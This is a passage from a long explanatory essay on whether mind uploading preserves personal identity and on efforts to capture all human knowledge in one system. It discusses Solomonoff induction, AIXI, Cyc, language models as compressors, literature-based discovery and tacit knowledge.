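1. The person at the end of each month is the same person as at the start of it.
2. If that is true of every month, the person at the end of the last month is the same person as at the start of the first.
3. So the fully uploaded person is Ruth.

Anyone who denies the first premise must hold that replacing 1% of a brain can kill someone. If the steps are smaller, they must hold that replacing even one neuron can, yet people lose neurons all the time without dying. Chalmers then speeds the process up. If Ruth survives it over months, she should survive it over hours, minutes or seconds, and it is hard to see why she wouldn't survive if the devices replaced her whole brain at once. But instant replacement is a form of destructive uploading, which, according to the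 first argument, she does not survive, so the two arguments can't both be sound.

Small steps alone can't preserve identity. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined surgeons replacing a person's cells, a few at a time, with cells like Greta Garbo's, until the patient had Garbo's looks, character and apparent memories. The same step-by-step reasoning implies that the patient would still be the original person, which few people would accept. Ruth's case seems different because she keeps her own memories and character. So the argument from gradual uploading already assumes that memories and character matter more to identity than living tissue, which a biological theorist denies.

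Another reply is that the intermediate stages matter. A ship whose owners replace its planks over many years is still the same ship, while a duplicate built from scratch is arguably a new one. Similarly, Ruth might survive a slow replacement but not an instant one. Chalmers considers this the pessimist's best reply. He is reasonably confident that a person would survive gradual uploading, especially if they stayed conscious throughout, but he would hesitate before undergoing destructive uploading. But survival can't require an unbroken stream of consciousness, because people survive general anaesthesia.

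Wiley and Koene (2015), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, argue that gradual replacement and scan-and-copy are equivalent with respect to personal identity. Both have roles in organisations that support brain preservation or emulation, and they want to defend scan-and-copy. A pessimist can use the same equivalence to argue that if copying kills the original person, gradual replacement also kills her, but more slowly.

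### A scan on Monday and a death on Friday

The theories of identity are easier to compare when the original and the upload exist together for a while. Suppose Ruth is terminally ill. On Monday a laboratory scans her brain without harming it and starts running the upload. At dinner on Wednesday, the woman and her brother end a long quarrel, which the upload doesn't know. On Friday she dies, and the upload keeps running.

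| Theory | Who is Ruth on Wednesday? | What happens to Ruth on Friday? |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological continuity without branching | Nobody | She has not existed since Monday |
| Bodily continuity | The woman | She dies |
| Closest continuer, decided once on Monday | The woman | She dies |
| Closest continuer, decided afresh each day | The woman | She becomes the upload |
| Parfit's view | It matters little | Most of what matters about her survives |

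On the psychological view, a later person is Ruth if her memories, intentions and character continue in that person through the right chain of causes. The woman and the upload both meet this condition on Monday evening, but they can't both be Ruth. Defenders can add that only one person can meet the condition, but then Ruth stops existing on Monday, even though a woman with her body and memories has just gone home. They could instead require memories to persist in the normal way, through a living brain, but then no upload is the original person.

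The main problem is that by Friday there are two people who have lived different weeks, and only one of them is dying. The upload's ignorance of the dinner matters less, because Ruth would still be alive if a drug erased her memories of the week.

The answer is clearest on the bodily view. The upload is not Ruth, because she is a living organism and the upload was never that organism. It is less clear which parts of the body count. Zanichelli and colleagues describe the opposing position, which holds that the brain is central because people can lose limbs, organs and even the cochleas in their ears and remain who they were. But if the brain is special because it stores memories and character, the bodily view begins to turn into the psychological one.

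Under the closest-continuer theory, which the philosopher Robert Nozick proposed in 1981, a later person is Ruth if that person continues her closely enough and nobody else continues her more closely. From Monday to Friday, the woman continues Ruth most closely. If we compare the woman and the upload each day, the upload becomes Ruth when the woman's heart stops, although nothing in the computer changes. If we compare them only once, Ruth dies on Friday, but she would have lived on as the upload if the laboratory had destroyed her brain on Monday. Chalmers notes that some people can't accept that survival depends on outside facts in this way.

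Parfit argued that psychological continuity, not identity, is what matters in survival. Monday's Ruth has that continuity with both the dying woman and the upload. In a similar case that Parfit discussed, a machine creates a traveller's replica on Mars but damages the traveller's heart, so that he dies a few days later. Parfit thought the traveller's situation was about as good as ordinary survival. This view should comfort Ruth more on Monday than on Friday, because the upload continues from who she was on Monday and has nothing of her last four days. Many people would object that the dying woman can't look forward to anything the upload will experience. Parfit would answer that this difference matters less than she thinks.

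His view doesn't settle practical questions either. If Ruth survives equally as the woman and as the upload, it is unclear which of them owns her house on Wednesday.

### How philosophers answer

The 2020 PhilPapers Survey asked professional philosophers whether replacing someone's brain with a digital emulation is survival or death. In PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 54% of the 1,016 who answered accepted or leaned towards the view that it is death, 27% favoured survival, and 19% gave another answer.

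Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, report that 23% of the 7,685 philosophers they invited completed the survey. The uploading question was compulsory for a random sixth of respondents and optional for the rest, so people with strong views might have distorted the result. In that sixth, after corrections for gender and specialism, 52% chose death and 25% chose survival. The others included people who skipped the question or didn't know the issue. The volunteers therefore don't explain the majority of about two to one for death.

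The survey also asked about a teletransporter, a machine that destroys a body and builds an exact duplicate from new matter. Philosophers were much more evenly split on this, with 40% saying the person would die and 35% saying they would survive. Those who thought people would survive one procedure tended to think so about the other, with a correlation of 0.65. Philosophers may have been more pessimistic about uploading because some doubted that software can be conscious. Functionalism was the most popular view of consciousness, but only 33% favoured it, and 67% thought the Chinese room doesn't understand Chinese.

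Philosophers' answers also varied with their views about identity. Chalmers reports that in the earlier 2009 survey, supporters of the psychological view favoured survival over death in the teletransporter by 67% to 22%, while supporters of the biological view favoured death by 70% to 12%. The psychological view was the most popular in 2020, at 44%, which makes the low figure for surviving an upload more notable. But the uploading question didn't distinguish gradual from destructive methods, so the survey can't show how many philosophers share Chalmers's preference for gradual uploading.

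A smaller survey, *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025), questioned 22 people who work on preserving human bodies or brains for possible revival. As a group, they thought emulation was the revival method most likely to be developed first, but they disagreed about whether it could genuinely bring a person back. Yet 17 of them said that traceable wiring throughout a preserved brain would convince them that it still held the information critical for identity and most long-term memories. The sample is tiny, but any disagreement about revival is surprising in a field that attracts optimists.

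### Overcoming a limit or creating a successor

Hayworth (2010), in *Killed by bad philosophy*, calls brain preservation followed by uploading "a cure for death". That is correct if the upload is conscious and the same person. In that case, Ruth's mind no longer depends on her brain, so she has overcome a limit that applied to every human before her.

If the upload is conscious but is somebody else, the technology has created a successor without that limit, and Ruth has died. The successor might love her family and finish the book she was writing, but Ruth hasn't escaped death, just as parents don't escape it by having children. If the upload isn't conscious, nobody has overcome the limit, although an emulated engineer could still do useful work. On Parfit's view, the difference between surviving and leaving a successor matters less, so uploading could be a partial escape from death even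 if the upload isn't strictly Ruth.

It is also uncertain whether the successor can escape death. Suppose a fire destroys the server and the laboratory restores the upload from a backup. If copying doesn't preserve a person, the restored upload is someone new, and the previous one died in the fire. Brenner (2024), in *Personal Ontology and Life after Death, Part 2*, examines several accounts of what an uploaded person would be, including a computer, a part of one, and a pattern. A pattern could survive the fire in a backup, but a particular computer could not. Anyone who thinks Ruth dies in destructive uploading because copying can't preserve her should therefore expect that a backup can't preserve her successor either.

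People who arrange to have their brains preserved already have to consider this, because they can leave instructions about what should be done with the brain. Someone who thinks a person can survive only in their original brain should ask future doctors to repair and revive it. Someone who accepts the psychological view could let the doctors scan the brain and discard it.

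## What it would mean to put all human knowledge into one algorithm

Mind uploading, if it worked, would preserve one person's knowledge. The hope for a single algorithm that holds all human knowledge is much older than computers, and people have meant at least four things by it.

| Reading | What the system contains | Main attempts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library | Documents and a way to find them | Otlet's card index, Wells's World Brain | Largely achieved by Wikipedia and search engines |
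| Logical calculus | Facts and rules in a formal language | Leibniz's universal language, Lenat's Cyc | Useful in narrow fields, never complete |
| Universal learner | A method for learning, but no facts | Solomonoff induction, Hutter's AIXI, Domingos's Master Algorithm | Exact in theory, impossible to run in full |
| Trained model | Patterns extracted from a body of data | Large language models | In wide use, limited by the data |

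A universal learner can be very short and contain no knowledge. A trained model holds a great deal of knowledge, but it is only one result of training on one body of data. "One algorithm for everything" sounds within reach partly because people imagine a single program with both the learner's generality and the model's knowledge.

### A library

In 1895, the Belgian lawyers Paul Otlet and Henri La Fontaine began a card index of everything ever published. Each card described one book or article and carried a number for its subject. The index grew to more than twelve million cards, and people could post a question to Brussels and pay for copies of the relevant ones. The Belgian government stopped supporting the project in 1934, and the German occupiers destroyed part of the collection in 1940.

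In *World Brain* (1938), the novelist H. G. Wells proposed a permanent world encyclopaedia that scholars would keep revising and anyone could consult on microfilm. He hoped that shared facts would make war less likely. Although they have not brought peace, Wikipedia and search engines now provide most of what Otlet and Wells wanted.

But a library can't draw conclusions. Suppose one article in it reports that a chemical lowers the level of a certain protein, and another reports that the protein causes a disease. The chemical might therefore treat the disease, but nobody will notice this until someone reads both articles.

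### A logical calculus

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz wanted to make reasoning mechanical. In 1679 he tried assigning numbers to concepts and multiplying the numbers to form new concepts. If animal is 2 and rational is 3, then human, defined as rational animal, is 6. "All humans are animals" is true because 6 is divisible by 2. Philosophers who disagreed could sit down and say, "Let us calculate." Leibniz thought a few well-chosen people could finish the work in five years.

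In this scheme, divisibility can show that one concept includes another, but not that two concepts exclude each other. If a stone is 5 and a rational animal is 6, nothing in arithmetic rules out 30, a rational animal that is also a stone. Leibniz tried using pairs of numbers instead, but he never completed the language. Completing it would also have required breaking every concept down into its parts.

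In 1984, the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat set out to do something similar by hand. He named the project Cyc, from "encyclopedia". His staff took common knowledge that people rarely write down and turned it into logical statements such as "every animal with a backbone has a mother". A program combined the statements to draw conclusions. By 2002 the project had used $60 million and 600 person-years of work, and by 2017 Cyc contained about 24.5 million statements.

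Lenat's team divided these statements into "microtheories". Each had to be free of contradictions, but one microtheory could contradict another. For example, Cyc could store "vampires don't exist" in one microtheory and "Dracula is a vampire" in another about fiction. This was sensible, but it gave up part of Leibniz's goal, which was a single calculus that would settle disagreements.

Cyc had some practical uses. The Cleveland Clinic, for instance, used it to let researchers search for information on heart surgery in ordinary language. But the computer scientist Pedro Domingos called the project a catastrophic failure, because it needed endless data to produce useful results and couldn't develop by itself. His criticism is fair if Cyc is judged by its original ambition, though it is harsh on the narrow applications.

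A logical calculus could not answer every question, however many people worked on it. In 1931, Kurt Gödel proved that if a consistent formal system includes basic arithmetic and a machine could list its axioms, some true statements about numbers cannot be proved in it.

Alan Turing proved a related limit in 1936. No program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. If a tester could do this, a programmer could write a program that runs the tester on its own code, then stops if the tester predicts that it will run forever and runs forever if the tester predicts that it will stop. The tester would be wrong either way, so it can't exist.

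Turing's result also explains Gödel's. Statements about whether a program stops can be translated into arithmetic. If a sound system could prove every true statement of arithmetic, a computer could list its proofs until it found one that settled whether a given program stops. Turing showed that no computer can do this for every program.

These theorems rule out a machine that can settle every question, but not one that holds what people already know, because people haven't settled those questions either. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein et al.) lists both results among the limits that even a superintelligence would face. Cyc's problem was more practical, since people could not type in common-sense knowledge fast enough.

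### A universal learner

If nobody can write all knowledge down, perhaps a machine could learn it. In *The Master Algorithm* (2015), Domingos conjectured that a single learning algorithm could derive all knowledge from data, including knowledge that nobody has yet. He thought such an algorithm would be the last thing people had to invent, much as I. J. Good had said of the ultraintelligent machine.

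Domingos divided machine learning into five schools, based on logic, neural networks, evolution, probability and analogy, and hoped to unify them in a single "Master Algorithm". His partial candidate attached a weight to each logical rule, so that an exception, such as a penguin to the rule "birds fly", makes the rule weaker instead of false. He acknowledged that this was not yet the Master Algorithm, and most of the progress in AI since then has come from neural networks alone.

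Ray Solomonoff published the basic ideas for a theoretical universal learner in November 1960. According to the obituary *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, he wanted a completely general theory of inductive reasoning. He later calculated what would happen if computers kept doubling their own speed.

Solomonoff's method predicts the next symbol in a sequence. This is less restrictive than it sounds, because a computer can store any data as a sequence of 0s and 1s, or bits. The method considers every possible computer program that could have produced the sequence so far, and gives each a weight of 2 to the minus its length in bits. A 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million. These are the chances of typing each program by tossing a coin for every bit. The total weight of a sequence x is

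M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), over all programs p whose output begins with x

The probability that the next bit is 0 is the weight of the sequence with a 0 added, divided by the weight of the sequence so far.

For example, suppose the data are 010101 and only two programs fit. A 10-bit program alternates forever, while a 15-bit program prints six alternating bits and then only 1s. The shorter program has 32 times the weight of the longer one, so the next bit is 0 with a probability of 32/33, or about 97%. If the next bit is 1, only the longer program still fits. The method keeps every explanation that fits the data but favours simple ones.

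The mixture is useful because its total error has a limit. The computer scientist Hutter (2000), in *Error Bounds for Universal Solomonoff Sequence Prediction*, gives Solomonoff's result for sequences of bits as

expected total squared error < ½ × ln 2 × K

Here K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the true source of the data. The bound may be off by a fixed amount that doesn't depend on the source. An error is the difference between the true and predicted probabilities of the next bit. If these are 0.7 and 0.6, the squared error is 0.01.

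If a source can be described in 1,000 bits, the total stays below about 347, however long the sequence is. (Some versions count the error on both possible symbols, which doubles the figure to 693.) A total of 347 means a typical error of less than two percentage points over a million bits, and less than a tenth of a point over a billion.

Such a limit is easiest to explain when the source involves no chance. If a 1,000-bit program produces the sequence, its weight is 2^(−1000), and it never drops out. Whenever the method gives the wrong bit a higher probability than the right one, at least half of the remaining weight belongs to programs that don't fit the next bit, and those programs drop out. The total weight starts at no more than 1 and can't fall below 2^(−1000), so the method can make at most 1,000 such mistakes, even if the sequence never ends. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal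 Induction* (2011) adds that for most positions in the sequence, the wrong bit gets a tiny probability, below one in a million around the millionth bit.

A thousand bits is only about as much information as a short sentence, but it is enough for the rules of many simple games. No one knows how many bits it would take to describe the sources of everything people know.

### From prediction to decisions

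Solomonoff's mixture makes predictions but doesn't choose actions. In 2000, Hutter combined it with actions and rewards in a theoretical agent called AIXI. At each step, AIXI takes an action, and its environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. AIXI starts with every computable environment, giving simpler ones more weight, and adjusts the weights to fit what has happened. It then calculates the average total reward of each possible plan, takes the first action of the best one, and repeats the calculation after the next observation. Someone has to choose how much later rewards count compared with immediate ones, because the theory doesn't specify this.

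In 2007, Shane Legg and Hutter turned the same idea into a measure of intelligence:

score of an agent = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) × V(ν), over all computable environments ν

K(ν) is the length of the shortest program for an environment, and V(ν) is the total reward the agent can expect in it. AIXI has the highest possible score, and Genewein and colleagues explain in *From AGI to ASI* that it is optimal in this precise sense. No other agent gets a higher average reward with these weights, although AIXI does not get the highest reward in every environment.

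Suppose there are only two environments. The first has a weight of ¾, and in it pressing a red button gives a reward of 1 and pressing a blue one gives nothing. The second has a weight of ¼, and in it blue gives 2 and red gives nothing. If AIXI can press only once, it presses red, because the average reward is 0.75 for red and 0.5 for blue. In the second environment it would get nothing, and an agent that always presses blue would do better. If AIXI could press more than once, it would switch to blue as soon as red gave no reward.

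AIXI also explores without a separate instruction. If trying an unfamiliar action is likely to reveal something that leads to more reward later, AIXI's calculation already includes that benefit.

The claim that AIXI is the most intelligent possible agent is partly circular, because AIXI maximises exactly what the score measures. Hutter admitted in *Algorithmic Randomness as Foundation of Inductive Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence* (2011) that the main difficulty was finding a definition of "optimal" that is demanding but achievable, rather than proving that AIXI is optimal.

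### Why nobody can run it, and other limits

No computer can run Solomonoff's method or AIXI in full. To find the weight of a sequence, it would have to identify every program that produces that sequence. Some programs run forever without printing the next bit, and Turing's result implies that no general test can identify them all. A computer can raise its estimate towards the right value by running more programs for longer, but it can't calculate how much error remains.

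Even a limited search soon becomes hopeless, because there are more than 10^300 programs of up to 1,000 bits. Much simpler versions work on small problems. In 2011, Joel Veness and colleagues, including Hutter, ran one that learned to play noughts and crosses, a tiny version of poker, and a form of Pac-Man in which the player sees only part of the maze.

The weights also depend on the programming language, which theorists call the reference machine. A program that is short in one language may be long in another. Solomonoff showed that the difference has a limit, because an interpreter of fixed length can run one language's programs in the other. But if the interpreter is 1,000 bits long, a source that takes 1,000 bits in one language may take 2,000 in the other, which doubles the bound on the error.

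This only delays a predictor, which recovers from bad starting weights because it receives the next bit whatever it predicted. An agent may never recover, because its observations depend on its actions. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a "dogmatic prior" that makes AIXI follow any chosen routine as long as the expected rewards don't fall too close to zero. The prior gives a large weight to environments in which any departure from the routine ends all reward forever. AIXI therefore never departs from the routine, and never learns that doing so would have been harmless.

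In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum for intelligence if its weights come from one language and the score's weights come from another. Any computable agent can score arbitrarily close to the maximum with a suitable choice of language. They write that this "undermines all existing optimality results for AIXI". According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), adding more exploration can ease the problem. In the usual method, the agent picks an environment at random, in proportion to the current weights, and acts for a while as if that environment were the real one.

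AIXI also can't model itself as part of its world. It considers only computable environments, and AIXI is not computable, so none of the environments it considers contains AIXI. It could learn that a falling anvil destroys computers without being able to represent that it runs on a computer itself. It can't represent a second AIXI that it has to negotiate with, either. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* extends the theory to environments that can contain other universal agents, but this doesn't make the theory a practical algorithm.

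### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s, seem to rule out a universal learner. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) describes the version for problems with two possible answers. On average over all such problems, every learning algorithm gets exactly 50% of new cases right, no better than tossing a coin.

Suppose a learner knows whether three mushrooms are edible or poisonous and has to classify a fourth. Of the 16 ways to label four mushrooms, two match what the learner knows. The fourth mushroom is edible in one and poisonous in the other. If both are equally likely, nothing the learner knows about the first three can help with the fourth.

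The theorems therefore depend on giving equal weight to every possible problem, and nearly all possible problems are noise. Fewer than one in a million long strings of 0s and 1s have a description at least 21 bits shorter than the string itself. So averaging evenly over all problems tests a learner almost entirely on cases where there is nothing to learn.

Real problems are not an even sample of all possible ones. For example, mushrooms that look alike usually belong to the same species, and members of a species are usually poisonous for the same reason. In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011), Tor Lattimore and Hutter proved that some algorithms do better than others if simpler problems have more weight, as in Solomonoff's mixture. They also found algorithms that do very well on every problem with structure, but these are computable only in the limit, so a computer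 can approach their answers but cannot determine when it has reached them.

This reply assumes that the world has simple patterns, and past success can't prove that it does without assuming that the future will resemble the past. But people rely on the same assumption whenever they learn anything. So the theorems rule out a learner that works without any assumptions about the world, but allow one that works wherever there is a simple enough pattern.

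### A trained model

The mathematical definition of AIXI fits on one line and doesn't include the boiling point of water. A large language model can give the boiling point because its training text stated it many times. If engineers ran the same learning algorithm only on records of chess games, the resulting model might play chess but couldn't give the boiling point of water.

Genewein and colleagues point out in *From AGI to ASI* that AIXI should be compared with the procedure that trains a language model, so comparing it with a chatbot is misleading. The trained model's counterpart is AIXI after it has received the same data. A more specialised algorithm may still do better on a particular set of tests, but AIXI would eventually outperform it as the tests widened to include all computable tasks.

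Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, argue that training on internet text is a bounded approximation of universal prediction. Internet text contains recipes, court judgments, chess games and computer programs, and a model has to infer which kind of text it has been given from the words so far. The best possible predictions come from a mixture of all the sources, each weighted by how common it is in the training data and how well it has fitted the text so far.

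This mixture has the same form as Solomonoff's, except that its starting weights come from the training data instead of the lengths of programs. A perfectly trained model would make the same predictions as this mixture, because training would have built the calculation into the model's fixed parameters. If the training data consisted of the outputs of all programs, in proportion to Solomonoff's weights, such a model would be Solomonoff's predictor.

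Several experiments support parts of this argument. Trained networks closely match the best possible predictions in cases where researchers can calculate them, such as flips of a coin whose bias changes without warning. A team led by Jordi Grau-Moya trained networks on the outputs of random programs, limiting each program's length and running time. Most random programs produce dull output, but choosing instructions more cleverly raised the yield of interesting programs 137-fold, and the networks' training carried over to other tasks. Genewein and colleagues, who include Hutter, are mostly reviewing their own work, but these are precise tests that the networks could have failed.

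Nobody can calculate the best predictions for models the size of a chatbot, so researchers measure compression instead. Better predictions produce smaller files because a computer can store a predictable symbol in less space than a surprising one. A symbol with a probability of ½ takes one bit, while one with a probability of 99% takes about a seventieth of a bit.

Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters that learned only from text, compressed images to 48% of their original size and recorded speech to 21%. PNG and FLAC, the standard formats for images and sound, compressed them to 62% and 30%. So the model had learned patterns that are useful well beyond text. Much smaller models trained on text did not show this ability, and roughly doubled the size of the image files.

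But nobody can read the compressed files without the model, which takes up about 140 gigabytes, 140 times the size of the test data. On these figures, it would have to compress about a terabyte of images to save enough space, compared with PNG, to make up for its own size. *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers* (2024) explains that a fair comparison has to count the model's size, and that very large models then do worse. Small models can beat the standard formats even when their size is counted, but according to Genewein and colleagues, only on the kinds of data they were trained on.

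### How far language models fall short

The title of *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) rejects the comparison with Solomonoff and adds that a singularity is not near without "symbolic model synthesis". The digits of pi show why the distinction matters. As far as anyone can tell, all ten digits appear equally often and in no pattern, so a predictor that uses only frequencies would guess the next digit correctly one time in ten. A short program can calculate every digit, so Solomonoff's method would soon stop making mistakes.

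Genewein and colleagues answer that language models do more than count frequencies. For instance, a network with 270 million parameters, trained on a chess engine's evaluations of positions, solved 95% of a set of chess puzzles without searching through possible moves, though it still played worse than the engine. This shows that a network can learn to imitate one complicated program from hundreds of millions of examples, which is a much weaker ability than finding whatever program produced new data.

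Genewein and colleagues admit several other gaps:

- A model can use only a limited amount of preceding text at once.
- Human writing doesn't cover the outputs of all programs.
- The theory gives no guarantee for data unlike the training data. Transformers trained on sequences of 256 symbols failed badly on sequences of 1,024, although the exact method works at any length.
- Language models systematically break a rule that a perfect mixture would obey.

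They conclude that the gap between today's models and Solomonoff's ideal is "still large" and will never close completely.

They also stress that a model can predict well without acting well. In one set of tests, leading models of the time could explain how to play noughts and crosses perfectly but often failed to play that way. One possible cause is that a predictor treats its own actions as evidence. In medical records, a prescription for a strong drug suggests that a doctor has examined the patient and found a serious illness. A pure predictor that wrote the prescription itself would continue as if this had happened, even though nobody had examined the patient.

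Even a very close approximation can fail badly on rare subjects. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) compares a perfect mixture with a model that is almost as good. Suppose the model's average loss over a whole sequence is 0.01 bits above the minimum, and one source in the mixture has a weight of one in a million. The perfect mixture's total error on that source is at most roughly 20, because the error grows with the logarithm of the source's rarity. The model's error can be roughly 10,000, because it has a second term equal to 0.01 divided by the weight. Averaged over all sources by weight, however, the model's additional error is less than 0.01.

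This can happen because some openings of a text occur almost only in one rare source. Predicting badly after such an opening barely raises a model's training loss, because the opening is so rare in the training data. But the opening appears every time in text from that source. Li and Teng used AI tools to develop and draft all their proofs, and say they then checked and revised them.

They also show that if developers drew one in every hundred training sequences from the neglected source, the term that had reached 10,000 would fall to about 1. But developers have to know which subjects they have neglected, and they can't learn that from a good average score.

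## What a single system can and cannot take from human knowledge

In 1986, Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, showed by hand what a system might gain by combining facts that no single reader has seen together.

### A treatment hidden in two sets of papers

Swanson studied Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold or stress makes the blood vessels in the fingers clamp shut. Some papers reported that patients' blood tends to be unusually thick and their platelets unusually sticky. Papers on fish oil reported that it makes blood flow more easily and platelets less sticky. The two sets of papers were almost unconnected, but together they implied that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's, which nobody had proposed.

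*Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* describes Don Swanson's method of searching for article titles on two subjects and listing the terms they shared. He called what he found this way "undiscovered public knowledge." He later connected magnesium with migraine, although he wasn't a doctor.

In a 1989 letter to a journal, *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, Swanson reported that doctors in Albany had since tried fish oil on 32 patients and found that it might help them tolerate cold. He took this as support for his method. The doctors' full report, *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), is more restrained. After six weeks of fish oil, the median time before an attack had risen from 31 minutes to 47. Among patients whose Raynaud's was not linked to another disease,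 5 of 11 on fish oil stopped having attacks in the test, compared with 1 of 9 on olive oil. The doctors concluded that patients with an underlying disease did not benefit. The results for the others are encouraging but depend on very few people.

A computer can search far more papers than Swanson could read, but it also finds far more connections. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* describes a program that ranked everything indirectly linked to Raynaud's. Fish oil came 1,025th when the program counted shared relationships, and 1,512th on a more elaborate statistical measure. Even with the better ranking, a laboratory testing the candidates in order would have needed about a thousand trials to reach fish oil. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that most possible paths between concepts in a large knowledge network are scientifically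 meaningless, and that only experiments can show which of the rest are correct.

Today's language models can probably do better than these rankings, because they can assess whether a proposed mechanism makes biological sense. Someone else would still have to test the treatments they propose.

### Why a crowd can beat its members

Pooling can also remove mistakes. Suppose three doctors each judge correctly 70% of the time whether a patient has a certain disease. All three are right in 34.3% of cases, and exactly two are right in 44.1%, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With eleven such doctors, the figure rises to about 92%.

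The calculation assumes that the doctors make their mistakes independently. If all three learned from the same faulty textbook, they will be wrong about the same patients, and the majority will be right only 70% of the time. Voting can even do harm. If a rare form of the disease misleads each doctor 60% of the time, the majority will be right in only 35% of those cases, while a single doctor would be right in 40%.

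*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes a chess program that outperformed every person whose data it learned from, and calls this effect "transcendence". This is much less than removing a limit on human beings, because the data may not include better players.

Researchers trained language models on the written moves of games from the website Lichess, without giving them the rules. Each model was trained only on games by players rated up to a set limit, which was 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models with limits of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. A player rated 450 points above an opponent can expect to score more than nine points out of ten, so the model trained on the weakest players had become much stronger than they were.

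It did so only when the researchers changed how it chose its moves. A model of this kind gives each possible move a probability. If it picks moves with those probabilities, it blunders about as often as the players it imitates. A setting called temperature adjusts the probabilities. The usual formula raises each one to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

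For example, suppose 40% of players find the winning move in a certain position, and 30% choose each of two blunders. At a temperature of 1, the model plays the winning move 40% of the time. At 0.1 it plays it about 90% of the time, and close to 0, almost always. Low temperature therefore works like a vote among the players. Zhang and colleagues prove that in their setting, a model that copies the probabilities exactly cannot beat the best of its sources.

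Most of the improvement came from a few positions. On average, lowering the temperature raised the model's chance of winning by only about two percentage points per move, but in some positions the gain was over five points. This makes sense because weak players often play reasonably until one bad mistake decides the game.

The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues think this is because stronger players choose more similar moves. They found less variety in the stronger players' games, though they could measure it only in common positions, mostly openings and endings. They liken a player rated 1000 to a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but say the same comparison doesn't hold between a 1500 player and a 2000 player. They add that their result is about removing errors and is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human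 experts.

### Denoising, selection and generalisation

Removing errors is only one way a model can outperform its sources. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways and tests them on invented facts, so that the models could not already know the answers. Simulated experts, each with incomplete or partly mistaken knowledge, wrote the training text.

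| How the model outperforms its sources | What the data need | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Denoising | Experts who make different mistakes | With 100 experts, each right about 20% of the facts, the model got over 80% right |
| Selection | Experts who write mostly about what they know | Nearly perfect, although each expert knew at most 10% of the facts |
| Generalisation | Facts that fit together, with many examples of combining them | 34% on questions no expert could answer, against 20% for simple shortcuts |

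Experts who are usually wrong can produce a model that is usually right. If 20 out of 100 people give the correct answer and the other 80 give many different wrong ones, the correct answer is still the most common.

But real people often share the same misconception. Selection can overcome this if the people who know a subject write most of the text about it. Suppose a lawyer is right about law 90% of the time and about cryptography 50% of the time, and a cryptographer is the reverse. Each gets 70% on a test that covers both subjects equally. If each writes 80% of the text in their own field, a model that imitates the mixture gets 82%. If they write equally about both, the model gets 70%, the same as either person. Selection therefore works badly on subjects where confident amateurs write more than specialists.

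Swanson's discovery was a case of generalisation. In the experiment, one expert might have learned which country an inventor came from, while another had learned that country's currency. The model learned almost all the individual facts but often failed to combine them. Rewording the training text raised its score on the combined questions from 34% to 37%. Letting it write down the intermediate step raised the score to over 60%, because each step was then a question that some expert could answer.

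Current reasoning models routinely write out intermediate steps, so the 34% figure would be a poor guide to their abilities. The test questions also specified which facts to combine, whereas Swanson first had to notice that the question was worth asking.

Abreu and colleagues leave out the discovery of skills that none of the sources had. Genewein and colleagues discuss one reason such discovery might be difficult, which they call the abstraction barrier. A model that learns mainly from human writing may only be able to recombine concepts people have already formed. They think a modern model whose training text contained only the science known before Newton would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity.

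Newton had only pre-Newtonian books to read, but he could experiment with prisms and pendulums. So the barrier may come more from learning only from text than from being a machine. Systems that search for answers and check them have produced results that were not in their training data. For example, Genewein and colleagues cite OpenAI's proof that a solution to the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluids under an external force, can become infinite in finite time. But a new proof can rely on old concepts, so such results don't show that the barrier is gone.

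### Knowledge that people can't put into words

Much of what people know is never written down. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". His best-known example is riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to tip to one side steers towards that side, and the faster the bicycle is moving, the gentler the turn should be. Cyclists follow this rule without knowing it, and nobody learns to ride by reading it.

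Scientists depend on tacit knowledge too. In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser. None managed it from written descriptions alone, and the ones that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one.

The best reply is that machines don't have to learn from descriptions. People can't explain how they recognise a friend's face, but engineers have trained programs on labelled photographs to recognise faces. A robot could likewise learn a skill from cameras and force sensors that record a person doing the work. Once one robot has learned a skill, engineers can copy it to every robot of the same design, which they can't do with a human apprentice's skill.

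Tacit knowledge is mainly an obstacle to a system that only reads. Sensors reduce the obstacle but don't remove it. A video of an operation shows where the scalpel went but not how much resistance the surgeon felt, and a sensor can record that resistance only if someone realises it matters. Genewein and colleagues also warn that watching others may not be enough to learn how to make decisions. A system might have to practise for itself, at the speed of the physical world.

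### Knowledge that is local and keeps changing

In "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that much of the knowledge an economy needs concerns particular times and places, such as which ship is about to sail half empty. This knowledge is scattered among millions of people and soon goes out of date. Hayek thought that no central planner could collect it all, but that prices let people act on it anyway.

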